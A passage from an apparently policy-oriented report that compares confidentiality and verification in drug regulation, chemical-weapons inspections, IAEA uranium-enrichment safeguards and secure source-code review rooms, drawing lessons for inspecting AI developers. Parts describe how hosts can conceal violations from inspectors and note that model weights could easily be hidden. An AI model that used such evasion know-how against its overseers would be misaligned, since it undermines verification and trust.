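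Companies also say that a letter gives only the agency's side and could cause needless alarm about a drug that later proves safe. But they can publish their own account. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* reported that Disc Medicine released its letter when it announced the rejection in February 2026, and that its chief executive told investors the company was proud to take part. The objection would be stronger if companies' own announcements had been more complete.

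The worry about candour is harder to answer. Dickos, Butler and Wicks ask whether FDA officials will soften their letters once they know the public will read them. Vaguer letters would make it harder for companies to fix their drugs and would tell outsiders less. Bank supervisors keep their criticisms secret partly to keep them candid. The FDA could limit this effect by publishing after a delay, but investors and patients would have to rely on the company's version until then.

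### When the company has to justify secrecy

American law makes it fairly easy to claim that business information is confidential, because the test depends largely on whether the company keeps it confidential. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped an older test that required the government to show that releasing such information would cause substantial competitive harm. A company therefore loses little by keeping everything confidential.

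Under the European procedure, a broad confidentiality claim takes a lot of work. Someone at the company has to go through the report and write a reason for each passage, knowing that the agency will probably reject most of them. This puts the work on the people who know best which details a rival could use. It also lets the agency check specific claims, for example by looking up whether a supposedly secret method is already in a patent or journal article. The agency couldn't do this if the company claimed only that the whole file was sensitive.

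The regulator still has to read the justifications, and the EMA's long suspension shows how easily that work can lapse. Some companies may also lose a genuine secret because they explained it badly. But courts have upheld the EMA's approach, whereas the FDA, which gave companies no say, has had to stop at least once. An AI regulator could apply the European rule to training records, so that a developer would have to mark the passages it wanted withheld and explain the harm, rather than publish a short summary and declare everything else a trade secret.

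This works because the company can explain its secret to the regulator in confidence. To show why a temperature setting is valuable, it may have to reveal the setting. A drug company loses nothing by doing so, because the EMA already has that information. A chemical plant may be trying to keep the setting from the foreign inspectors themselves, so it can't justify its confidentiality claim in the same detail without giving the secret away.

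## Managed access at chemical plants

A chemical company has little leverage over the inspectors who visit it under the Chemical Weapons Convention, since they come from abroad and leave within days. Yet the industry's trade associations supported the treaty and helped shape its inspection rules. Under those rules, inspectors promise to keep what they learn confidential, and companies can limit what inspectors see.

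### How the industry came to accept inspectors

During the treaty negotiations in Geneva, the United States pressed from 1984 for challenge inspections that a suspected state could not refuse and that could have reached any chemical plant. A paper from the Italian institute IAI described a widely shared view that the treaty might put more confidential information at risk than any earlier arms control agreement. IAI thought general principles, such as telling people only what they need to know, would probably fail without practical procedures behind them.

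The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented American producers, and its counterparts in Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia decided to work with the negotiators. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives publicly backed a ban on chemical weapons. They did not want the public to associate their companies with the poison gas Iraq had used in the 1980s. Unlike most of the diplomats, they also knew which draft rules would stop a production line or reveal a recipe.

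Governments tested the draft rules at working plants before finalizing them. The United States held a trial at an Akzo plant in West Virginia in February 1989, and more than a dozen other countries ran their own. Britain also rehearsed challenge inspections at its military sites. Its officials found that they could cover equipment, or show only part of a room, and still answer most of the inspectors' questions. This approach became managed access. In 1991 the United States dropped its demand for unrestricted access, partly to protect its own military secrets, and managed access went into the final text a year later.

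The companies had a commercial motive too. The treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay outside it, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association estimated that this could cost American firms up to $600 million a year in sales. It lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty, which the Senate did in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Access to foreign markets thus helped give companies a reason to accept inspection, as the need for a licence does in drug regulation.

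### Declarations and facility agreements

Each year companies declare what they do with certain chemicals, and their governments pass the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check them. The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and adds a fourth category for plants that could be converted to make weapons. The table combines time limits from *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide by UKNA, the British office that carries out the treaty, with inspection figures from the OPCW (2025).

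| Category | Example or description | Minimum notice | Longest inspection | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent with almost no peaceful use | 24 hours | No limit | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 48 hours | 96 hours | 42 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas now used to make plastics | 120 hours | 24 hours | 10 |
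| Other chemical production facilities | Plants making large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals | 120 hours | 24 hours | 137 |

The declarations contain quantities, locations and types of activity, but not manufacturing processes. According to UKNA, inspectors therefore know little or nothing about how a plant works until they arrive. Stealing every declaration from The Hague would not expose a company's processes, though it would reveal roughly how much the company made.

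A facility agreement settles in advance how one site will be inspected. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it covers which areas inspectors may enter, which records they may read, how they take and analyse samples, and where they store confidential papers. Plants handling Schedule 1 chemicals must have one. Schedule 2 plants normally have one unless the government and the OPCW agree it isn't needed, and plants in the other two categories get one only if their government asks. An agreement helps the two sides avoid spending the 96 hours allowed for an inspection on disputes over access. It also tells the host exactly where inspectors will go, which can help a company protect trade secrets or hide violations.

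### The Confidentiality Annex

Under the treaty's confidentiality annex, the OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs, and inspectors may not record anything they notice by accident that is unrelated to compliance. Photographs and plans needed only to inspect one plant can be kept locked up there. As far as possible, the OPCW stores information in a form that does not identify the plant.

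The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2017) defines information broadly enough to include samples, dust and filters, and notes that even inspectors' clothes could become a source. This is sensible because a trace of catalyst on a sleeve could be more useful to a rival than a page of notes.

A government can make information confidential simply by designating it so. It does not have to explain how disclosing each passage would cause harm, as drug companies must in Europe. One country has used this power to hide that it once had chemical weapons. The OPCW's annual report names seven of the eight states that declared them and calls the other "a State Party" at its own request. Many people believe it is South Korea. Such broad claims hardly hinder inspectors, because the designation controls who may read the information afterwards and does not limit where inspectors can go. However, outsiders cannot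 check the OPCW's conclusions.

The annex is weakest on remedies. The OPCW's Director-General must investigate an alleged leak and can discipline staff, but the organisation accepts no liability for what they disclose, so a company whose secret reached a competitor could not claim compensation from it. In 1998 Congress filled this gap for American companies by letting them sue the United States government over wrongs committed by international inspectors. Companies elsewhere depend on their own national law.

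### One inspection from notice to report

When the OPCW gives notice that it will inspect a British plant that makes a Schedule 2 chemical, UKNA telephones the company immediately. The inspectors may arrive only two days later. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also asks for the company's consent. If the company refuses, the government applies for a warrant, because the US constitution restricts searches of private property.

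Two to four inspectors usually come, or up to six if they plan to take samples. British officials meet them at an airport and check their equipment against an approved list. Two officials and a technical adviser from the government's defence laboratory stay with them throughout. These escorts must satisfy the inspectors and protect the company's secrets, and the two duties can conflict.

By then the company should have decided what it wants to protect. BIS leaves this to the company and treats information as confidential only if the company has identified it. Staff can remove papers, cover equipment, black out unrelated entries in records and log off computers. They can also "hide in place", which means leaving a sensitive machine uncovered and planning the tour so that nobody pays attention to it. Covering the machine would show inspectors that there is something to ask about. Hiding in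 place protects secrets well, but it would conceal a violation equally well.

The visit begins with a briefing of up to three hours, in which the company explains the site, its products and the basis of its declaration. The inspectors then set up in a room that they lock and seal whenever they leave. They tour the plant and agree on a plan. They can ask to see control rooms, laboratories, warehouses, waste treatment and disused buildings.

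Inspectors look at some places that seem to have little to do with production. BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections* lists features that could point to Schedule 1 chemicals, including armed guards, decontamination equipment, blast protection, unusually resistant metals in the pipework and a medical room ready to treat nerve agent poisoning. BIS advises companies to point out that these are absent, or to explain why they have them. These signs are useful because a company can show whether they are present without revealing a process, and because a plant making nerve agent needs worker protections that are hard to hide.

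The next stage is at a desk. For a Schedule 2 plant, inspectors check three years of records and the current year to date by adding up what came in and what went out. BIS suggests this formula for production:

opening stock + amount produced = amount transferred + closing stock

If the plant began the year with 20 tonnes, made 100 and shipped 90, it should have 30 tonnes left. If the tanks hold only 25, the company must account for the other five, perhaps as waste or as residue left in drums. Inspectors test the totals against individual batch records that they pick. They learn from the calculation how much the plant makes and sells, but not the temperatures, catalysts or yields at each step. BIS considers spot checks sufficient at Schedule 3 plants, whereas UKNA tells British ones to expect the full calculation.

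Inspectors write a preliminary report within 24 hours of finishing. The company and its escorts read the draft, correct mistakes and ask for the removal of sensitive business information. Both sides then sign two copies, and a final report follows in about two weeks. In Britain, officials check after the signing that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are taking no documents without the company's consent. American plants keep all the records that inspectors have read, unless the plants agree otherwise.

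Most errors that inspectors find are clerical, such as an old address or a wrong product code, and the company corrects them in its next declaration. Inspectors record an undeclared plant or a seriously wrong figure as an issue requiring further attention. The worst result is an "uncertainty", which inspectors can report if missing records or refused access stopped them from confirming that no chemicals had gone to weapons. UKNA describes these as very rare. An uncertainty suggests to every other member that the country may be breaking the treaty, and the company may face prosecution under British law.

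That result makes managed access an accommodation at a routine inspection. A company may withhold something, but if the company leaves the question unanswered, the inspectors don't have to give it the benefit of the doubt. UKNA also warns companies to use covers sparingly, because routine use will arouse suspicion and lead to more requests.

### Testing for listed chemicals only

Inspectors sometimes take samples, mostly at Schedule 2 plants. Plant staff draw them while the inspectors watch, and the analysis normally takes place on site. The usual instrument turns the sample into vapour and sends it through a long, thin tube, which different substances leave at different times. A second stage breaks up the molecules and measures the masses of the fragments, whose pattern identifies each substance.

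A full readout could be ruinous for a company, because it covers everything in the sample, including solvents, by-products and traces of catalyst, from which a chemist could work out the process. Inspectors can therefore run the software in a "blinded" mode, which compares the patterns with a library that the OPCW maintains and shows the inspectors only matches with chemicals relevant to the treaty. For challenge inspections, the treaty expressly lets the host restrict analysis to checking whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present.

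Blinded analysis is a simple information barrier, and both sides have to trust the equipment. It travels under seal to assure inspectors that the host has not tampered with the library. Erasing the hard drives assures the host that the hidden readout will not leave the site, and this protects the company as much as any promise of confidentiality.

The software can also report a false match, because different molecules may produce similar patterns. Inspectors then need more data to rule the match out, and that data may be what the company wanted to hide. An honest company will usually agree to show more, since the alternative is a report that it had a nerve agent ingredient on site.

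A harder problem is that a search restricted to listed chemicals can miss banned ones, because the treaty bans any toxic chemical made for use as a weapon, listed or not. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in 2018, but member states' decision to add these agents to the lists took effect only in June 2020. Until then, such a search would not have reported them. The restriction is a workable compromise for known weapons, but it lets new ones go undetected unless other evidence, such as the safety equipment, reveals them.

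### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections are limited to sites that governments have declared, but a challenge inspection can take place anywhere in a member state. Any other member can request one by giving the site's location and explaining what it suspects, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

The rules for access are in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, a part of the treaty's verification annex. The host must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to constitutional rules on property and searches, and may protect national security. It may:

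- remove sensitive papers and cover displays, stores and equipment
- log off computers and turn off instruments that display data
- restrict sample analysis to listed chemicals
- have inspectors choose a number of buildings, or rooms within a building, instead of seeing them all
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas

The host must still try to resolve any suspicion about what it covers or closes off, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. If its answer is unconvincing, inspectors can report that.

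Random selection is the cleverest of these measures because the host can't predict which buildings the inspectors will choose. If one building out of 50 contains a violation and inspectors pick five, they have a 10% chance of finding it. If five buildings contain violations, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 42%, so the method is better at detecting a large programme spread over a site than a single laboratory. A host that wants to be sure inspectors find nothing must still clean up every building, which takes time.

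Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host country that uses every delay allowed in a challenge inspection has about five days between learning which site inspectors want to see and letting them in. Inspectors can land as little as 12 hours after the host learns the site. The host then has up to 36 hours to bring them there and up to 72 more to negotiate the boundary, so it must let them in no later than 108 hours after they landed. Within 12 hours of the landing, it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. Inspectors can examine departing trucks, but they have no right to search people or private passenger cars.

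Under these rules, it would be hard to smuggle out a contaminated reactor or remove every trace of contamination in five days. An AI developer could hide evidence much more easily, because a model's weights fit on a pocket-sized drive. Logging off the computers would also defeat the purpose of an AI inspection, because the model exists only on them, whereas a chemical plant's computers mostly hold information about the thing being inspected. Random selection would transfer better to AI. Inspectors could choose which training runs or checkpoints to examine, provided that the developer had already committed to a complete list.

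### The American conditions

When the Senate approved the treaty in 1997, it attached 28 conditions. One required the president to certify that no sample taken in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad. The law Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the treaty also lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.

The ban on exporting samples does limited harm to routine inspections, because inspectors do most of the analysis on site. It matters more when a result is in dispute. The treaty lets inspectors send samples to laboratories that the OPCW has tested and approved, and they use laboratories in several countries so that no single government controls the result. Under the ban, samples could go only to approved laboratories in the United States, which work for the government under inspection. The OPCW could reduce the risk of that government influencing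 the result by including control samples whose contents it already knows. With that safeguard, the ban might still count as an accommodation, though a weak one.

By contrast, a president's power to refuse an inspection is a surrender in the terms used here, even if no president ever uses it. The treaty already allows a host to protect national security by managing access, but inspectors who are turned away altogether have nothing to examine.

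The treaty forbids reservations to its articles, and to its annexes where a reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. The annexes are as binding as the articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The Senate called its demands conditions instead of reservations, but a condition can keep inspectors out just as a reservation can. Critics worried that other governments would copy the conditions.

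Britain has taken the opposite position. UKNA tells companies that member states cannot refuse an inspection or sampling, and that samples may go to OPCW-approved laboratories if there is nowhere suitable to analyze them on or near the site. The United States did not host its first commercial inspection until 2000. Other industrial countries resented the delay because their companies had to bear the burden of inspections while their American competitors did not.

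### What the inspections have found

The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024. The UK government called for a return to 241 a year in its *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026). The OPCW has carried out more than 3,000 industry inspections since 1997, according to Diplomat Magazine's *OPCW reaches three thousand industry inspections milestone*. China's civilian industry had received 567 inspections by mid-November 2026, 25 of them that year, according to the Chinese industry ministry's notice *上海江苏三企业通过禁止化学武器组织现场视察* (2026).

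No company is publicly known to have lost a secret through a routine OPCW inspection. The organisation's best-known breaches of confidentiality concerned its inquiry into an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, rather than industry. In 2020 it announced that investigators had found two former inspectors responsible. Outsiders have also tried to hack the OPCW. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers who had parked a car full of hacking equipment beside its headquarters. Collecting little information and leaving most records at the plants limits what hackers could steal from the organisation.

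Routine inspections can detect a false declaration, a missing quantity of a Schedule 2 chemical, or a listed chemical where it should not be. They are thorough at Schedule 2 plants, where they took an average of 18 inspector-days each in 2024. British Schedule 2 plants are inspected every three or four years on average. Inspections of other chemical production facilities took about eight inspector-days each and are much less frequent. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) shows 13 inspections of British plants in this category from 2023 to 2025, while about 70 organisations a year declared such production. At that rate, an average plant would be inspected about once every 16 years. The OPCW weights its selection by risk, so a suspicious plant should be inspected more often.

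These plants also get five days' notice of an inspection. In that time, an owner could stop making a forbidden chemical and clean the equipment, though the records would have to match and some residue might remain. No routine inspection is publicly known to have exposed a weapons programme. That may mean the owners of declared commercial plants are honest, or that a government with such a programme would put it elsewhere.

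Challenge inspections are meant to find it there, but nobody is known to have requested one. UKNA's guide records none, and the OPCW confirmed that it received no request in 2024. Members have had suspicions, however. The OPCW spent more than a decade trying to resolve gaps in Syria's declaration under special mandates. In 2021, 45 countries used the treaty's milder procedure to put written questions to Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny.

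A government has several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. Naming a site may reveal how its spies found it, and the accused state may respond with a request of its own. If the inspectors arrive after a clean-up and find nothing, the accused state can cite their report as proof of innocence. The longer governments go without making a request, the more hostile the first one will look.

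Britain and other countries have held practice challenge inspections with the OPCW. These test whether inspectors can reach a site in time, agree on a boundary and negotiate over covered equipment. But the host of an exercise wants it to succeed, so practice can't show how much inspectors would learn if a government delayed them and covered equipment as much as the rules allow to hide a weapon.

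## Inspecting enrichment plants without seeing the centrifuges

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects uranium enrichment plants throughout the year, so its methods have been used far more than the chemical treaty's challenge inspections. These plants use centrifuges, fast-spinning machines whose design is usually the operator's most valuable secret. Inspectors can do most of their work by measuring the uranium that enters and leaves the plant, without seeing inside a centrifuge.

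Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need between 3% and 5%, while a bomb typically needs about 90%. The operator turns the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feeds it into centrifuges, which separate the lighter uranium-235 atoms from the heavier ones. Each centrifuge raises the concentration only slightly, so the operator pipes many together into a cascade. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how the operator connects them.

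Inspectors therefore mainly need to know about the pipes, whereas the commercial secret is mostly inside the centrifuges. Governments want the design kept secret as much as companies do, because knowing it would help other countries build their own plants.

### The duty to protect industrial secrets

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA check their nuclear material. The 1972 model for their agreements, found in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), obliges the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs. A country can keep its most sensitive design documents at home and let inspectors read them there. It can also reject individual inspectors, although the IAEA's board may act if repeated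 refusals hinder inspections.

The model agreement also lets a country request a "special material balance area" around a commercially sensitive step in the process. Inspectors can then account for the uranium that enters and leaves the area without examining the step itself.

Under the Additional Protocol, a host can tell the IAEA in advance where it will want managed access. But inspectors already visiting a site need to give only two hours' notice to see another part of it. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) recommends building plants so that inspectors arriving at such short notice won't see any secrets. It also warns that a host that conceals too much may have to answer to the IAEA's board.

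### The Hexapartite compromise

Operators at first tried to keep inspectors out of the centrifuge halls. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a former IAEA official recalls that the operator at Almelo in the Netherlands refused inspectors entry. They could work outside the hall, but from there they couldn't give any assurance that the operator was not diverting uranium or enriching it further than declared.

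According to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), which draws on released government files, disagreements over access delayed a standard inspection approach for more than a decade. In November 1980, the six countries that held centrifuge technology (the United States, Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia) began negotiating one with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands ran their enrichment business jointly but struggled to agree on a common position. By late 1981, the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors over the plant at Almelo.

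West Germany and Japan also disagreed with the United States about whether inspectors should look for undeclared activities. The negotiators left that question open and agreed on practical measures. In February 1983 they concluded that the best solution was limited-frequency unannounced access to the centrifuge halls (Menzel, 1984, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*). They wanted it to apply equally to every country with the technology, so no company would have to show inspectors more than its competitors did.

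By 2009, according to Durst and colleagues, inspectors typically made 4 to 14 of these visits a year at times the host could not predict. They usually entered within two hours of giving notice. In the hall they look for extra equipment that could feed in or withdraw uranium, and for cascades that the operator has joined end to end. They can measure the enrichment of the gas through the pipe walls and wipe surfaces for traces of highly enriched uranium. To spot changes, they compare the hall with reference photographs, which stay at the plant in a container that both the IAEA and the national authorities have sealed.

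Durst and colleagues stress that inspectors do not need to examine the rotors, bearings or housings. Operators generally don't allow permanent video cameras in the centrifuge hall and seldom let inspectors take gas samples there. These limits protect the design, but they make inspectors depend heavily on visits. The IAEA aims to detect a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, but four visits a year leave an average gap of three months, so a plant with so few visits needs other safeguards as well.

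### How the uranium balance works

A centrifuge can't create or destroy uranium. Whatever enters the plant must come out as product or waste, or remain inside. Inspectors can check this twice, once for all the uranium and once for the uranium-235 alone:

feed = product + waste

uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in waste

Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium and makes product at 4% and waste at 0.3%. The two equations allow only one answer for the amount of product:

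1,000 × (0.711 − 0.3) ÷ (4 − 0.3) = 111.1 kg

| | Uranium | Share of uranium-235 | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 1,000 kg | 0.711% | 7.11 kg |
| Product | 111.1 kg | 4% | 4.44 kg |
| Waste | 888.9 kg | 0.3% | 2.67 kg |

If the operator secretly removes 10 kg of product, the cylinders leaving the plant will be 10 kg short. The operator could make up the weight by adding 10 kg of natural uranium to the waste. The first equation would then balance, but the second would still be about 0.33 kg short, because natural uranium contains much less uranium-235 than the stolen product. Inspectors can detect this shortfall by weighing cylinders and measuring their enrichment with radiation detectors and laboratory analysis of samples, without learning anything about how the centrifuges work.

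The recorded and measured stocks of uranium never match exactly, because some uranium sticks to pipes and filters and every instrument has an error. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for". If it approaches 75 kg of uranium-235 at an enrichment plant, the agency may ask for more checks. A plant that processes 5,000 tonnes of natural uranium a year handles about 35.6 tonnes of uranium-235, so an error of 0.2% would be about 71 kg. A theft of a given size is therefore easier to detect from the balance at a small plant than at a large one.

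It also works only for things that nobody can copy. A developer can copy model weights without causing a shortfall in any account, so AI inspectors would have to measure something else, such as a data centre's power use or network traffic.

### What the balance misses

The operator could bring in another 1,000 kg of natural uranium without declaring it, enrich it in the same centrifuges, remove the extra 111.1 kg of product and hide the waste. The accounts for the declared cylinders would still balance, and the plant would merely seem less efficient than it was.

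The operator could also rearrange the pipes to make bomb material. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016) analyzed this in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, using a commercial plant that could fuel about 30 large reactors and had eight units of ten cascades each. The operator reconnects one unit so that nine of its cascades enrich 5% uranium to about 34% and the tenth enriches that to 94%, while the other seven units keep supplying 5% uranium. Once the new arrangement was running, the plant could make enough material for about 17 bombs a month if it could also draw on ten days' stored production. The balance would eventually reveal the missing uranium, but perhaps only after the operator had the bomb material.

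| Cheating | Does the balance expose it? | What could close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Removing declared uranium | Yes, if the amount exceeds the measurement error | Seals on cylinders and automatic stations that weigh and measure them |
| Enriching undeclared uranium | No | Visits to look for extra connections, and flow meters on the main pipes |
| Rearranging cascades to make bomb material | Perhaps too late | Unannounced visits, wipe samples and enrichment monitors on the pipes |

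An enrichment monitor measures the radiation, temperature and pressure of the gas in a pipe to calculate the share of uranium-235. The IAEA was beginning to install a new model in 2016. Scales could also track the weight of each cylinder as it empties or fills, but they belong partly to the operator, so the readings are not fully independent. Goldston and colleagues therefore suggest adding flow meters under IAEA seal.

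An operator could get around all these instruments by claiming that a unit was closed for maintenance. The monitors would show no gas, as expected, while workers rearranged the pipes. Inspectors could visit every time this happened, but frequent maintenance would make that expensive. Goldston and colleagues propose seals on the points where someone could connect a new pipe, and sensors for hydrogen fluoride, a gas that forms when uranium hexafluoride leaks into moist air. The IAEA could use either to decide which closures to inspect, and the centrifuges could stay covered throughout.

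### The panels at Resende

In 2000 the Brazilian state company INB hired the navy to build an enrichment plant at Resende, using centrifuges the navy had designed. IAEA inspectors came in April 2004, before the plant began operating, and found panels hiding much of the equipment. According to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection*, Brazil restricted the inspectors to the area around the plant and to monitoring the uranium that entered and left.

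Brazil said its design was unique and commercially valuable because each centrifuge had two magnetic bearings where others had one. A magnetic bearing holds the spinning rotor in place without touching it. Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test* says Brazil was reportedly worried that two hours' notice of an inspection would not give it enough time to cover the sensitive parts. Permanent panels would solve that problem, but they would also cover the centrifuges on every visit, even when inspectors had a good reason to look behind them.

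The IAEA wanted to see the centrifuges, as it did at other plants. Its spokesperson, Melissa Fleming, said this was necessary to be "absolutely sure" that nobody could divert nuclear technology from the plant. Brazil's refusal looked worse because inspectors were investigating Iran's formerly secret enrichment programme at the time, and the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had just admitted selling centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

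On 18 October Brazil announced a compromise, and three inspectors visited the next day. Dawn's *UN experts inspect Brazilian N-plant* (2004) reported that the inspectors were to check the plant against the design information Brazil had sent before building it. They could see pipes, valves, connections and sampling points, but other parts of the centrifuges remained behind panels. The head of Brazil's nuclear commission said the IAEA was no longer asking for "total and unrestricted access".

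Inspectors returned on 16 November. Nine days later, IAEA director-general Mohamed ElBaradei announced an agreement in principle that he said would allow credible inspections and protect Brazil's commercial secrets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil could apparently keep the bearings covered in the first module, a group of four cascades, but had to redesign the centrifuge casings for later modules. The IAEA also planned extra seals and surveillance where uranium entered and left the cascades.

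The redesigned casings were probably the best part of the deal. A casing can hide a single machine's bearing while leaving its pipes in view, whereas a large panel could hide a pipe too. The casings also remove the need to put up a panel before a visit.

### Whether Brazil set a precedent

During the negotiations, *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* (2004), an article in *Science*, argued that the outcome would set a precedent for Iran. The NPT gave no legal ground for treating the two countries differently, so if Brazil could hide its centrifuges, Iran could demand to do the same. The article also warned that inspectors could not easily rule out a hidden uranium supply behind the screen.

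Brazil replied that inspectors would see everything entering and leaving the plant, and that this should be enough. The IAEA had also let Brazil's navy shield the centrifuges at a smaller pilot plant for several years, which gave Brazil a precedent of its own. The critics answered that Resende would handle far more uranium, so more could go missing within the measurement error.

The critics were right that accounting alone would not have been enough, since it can't expose undeclared feed, so accepting Brazil's April position would have been a surrender in the terms used here. The critics' worry about measurement error was weaker, because the error grows with the amount of uranium a plant handles, and the article expected Resende to reach, by 2014, only about a twentieth of the capacity of the commercial plant that Goldston and colleagues describe. The October offer went beyond accounting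 by showing inspectors the pipes. The settlement was an accommodation as long as inspectors could trace every pipe and confirm that none led behind the panels.

The critics also doubted Brazil's motive, thinking it was more likely hiding that its centrifuges came from designs belonging to Urenco, the British, German and Dutch enrichment company. Brazil insisted that the technology was its own. A stolen design would have been embarrassing and perhaps illegal, but the IAEA was there to check what happened to the uranium, so the panels mattered to its inspection only if they hid a pipe connection.

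Iran did not end up with the lighter inspections the critics feared. In January 2016 the IAEA announced that it would use its new enrichment monitor to verify Iran's commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal. But Iran accepted that deal in exchange for sanctions relief, so the outcome doesn't show how Iran would have used the Brazilian precedent in an ordinary negotiation over access.

### How the plant is inspected now

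INB opened the first cascade at Resende in 2006 and has since completed the first stage of the plant, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *INB completes first stage of uranium enrichment plant*. The IAEA inspects the plant with ABACC, an agency that Brazil and Argentina set up in 1991 to check each other's nuclear material.

ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. The inspectors work in their own countries' nuclear industries, and both countries enrich uranium, so Brazil admits people from a neighbour's industry to plants whose design it considers secret. Brazil may find this easier to accept because Argentina has to admit Brazilians in return, so an inspector who stole a secret would put both countries' secrets at risk.

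ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists three enrichment facilities in Brazil and 15 unannounced inspections across all the country's nuclear sites in 2024. It also records the first routine use at an enrichment plant of a method that captures uranium hexafluoride on alumina pellets instead of collecting it as a gas. ABACC reported that six of its inspectors and six from the IAEA took a course on inspecting Brazil's enrichment plants in December 2025, held partly at Resende. It is unclear whether the panels in the first module are still there.

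Brazil still had not signed the Additional Protocol at the end of 2025. Inspectors can check the declared plant at Resende, but they lack the protocol's wider rights to visit other places in Brazil and look for undeclared enrichment.

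## Secure rooms for reading source code and training data

Inspectors at an enrichment plant can leave the centrifuges covered because they measure uranium instead. Software inspectors rarely have an alternative to reading the code. A backdoor in a telephone exchange's software may be only a few lines among a million, and someone has to search the code to find it. Companies that agree to such a search usually insist on a secure room, where outsiders can examine everything but take no copies away.

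### The usual rules

American courts worked out much of the detail in patent lawsuits, where a company may have to let a rival's lawyers and experts read its source code, the text that programmers write. The federal court for Northern California publishes a model order for these cases, and recent orders on AI training data follow a similar pattern. The rules vary from case to case, but these are common:

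| Rule | What it is meant to prevent | What it costs the reader |
|---|---|---|
| A computer with no internet connection | Sending files out | Readers need permission to install their own software |
| No phones or cameras | Photographing the screen | Readers must rely on notes |
| Supervised notes, with no copied passages | Copying the material by hand | The host may learn what interests the reader |
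| A cap on printed pages | Rebuilding the code on paper | Readers must guess early which pages will matter |
| Advance approval of each reader | Admitting a rival's employee | Fewer experts qualify |
| A log of who viewed what | Leaks that nobody can trace | The log can reveal the line of inquiry |
| Limits on later work | Using remembered secrets for a competitor | Some experts refuse the job |

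Only the limits on later work deal directly with what people remember, and these limits tend to be narrow. The Californian model order bars people who have seen a company's most sensitive technical information from helping to write patents in the same field until two years after the case ends, but it doesn't stop them from taking a job with a competitor.

### Governments reading Microsoft's code

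Microsoft began letting governments read the source code of Windows in 2003, and China joined the programme that year. Foreign governments feared that Microsoft might have left a back door for American spies. After Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance in 2013, Microsoft opened review centres, including one in Brussels in 2015 and one in Beijing in 2016. Officials can examine the code there without taking a copy home.

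No law required Microsoft to let governments read its source code, but it wanted to keep selling to them. It also decides which products to show. The visiting agencies rarely publish what they find, so outsiders can't judge how well the reviews work.

A reviewer may also find a security weakness, which can be more dangerous to leak than the code itself. In 2017 Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let a contractor for a Russian defence agency review ArcSight, a program the Pentagon used to spot attacks on its networks. The company said that it had supervised the review at its own site and that no code had left the premises. Those precautions protect the code, but they can't stop a reviewer from remembering a weakness. Nobody has shown that Russia exploited a weakness found in this review.

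### Huawei's centre in Banbury

Britain went further by arranging for permanent staff to read a supplier's source code. The telephone company BT had used equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei since 2005, and other British networks followed. In November 2010, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the British government. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, whom the government vetted to the level it requires of its own intelligence officers.

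Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had assumed that GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, ran the centre. In its June 2013 report, *Foreign Investment in the Critical National Infrastructure*, the committee warned that Huawei was "effectively policing themselves" and recommended that GCHQ employ the staff.

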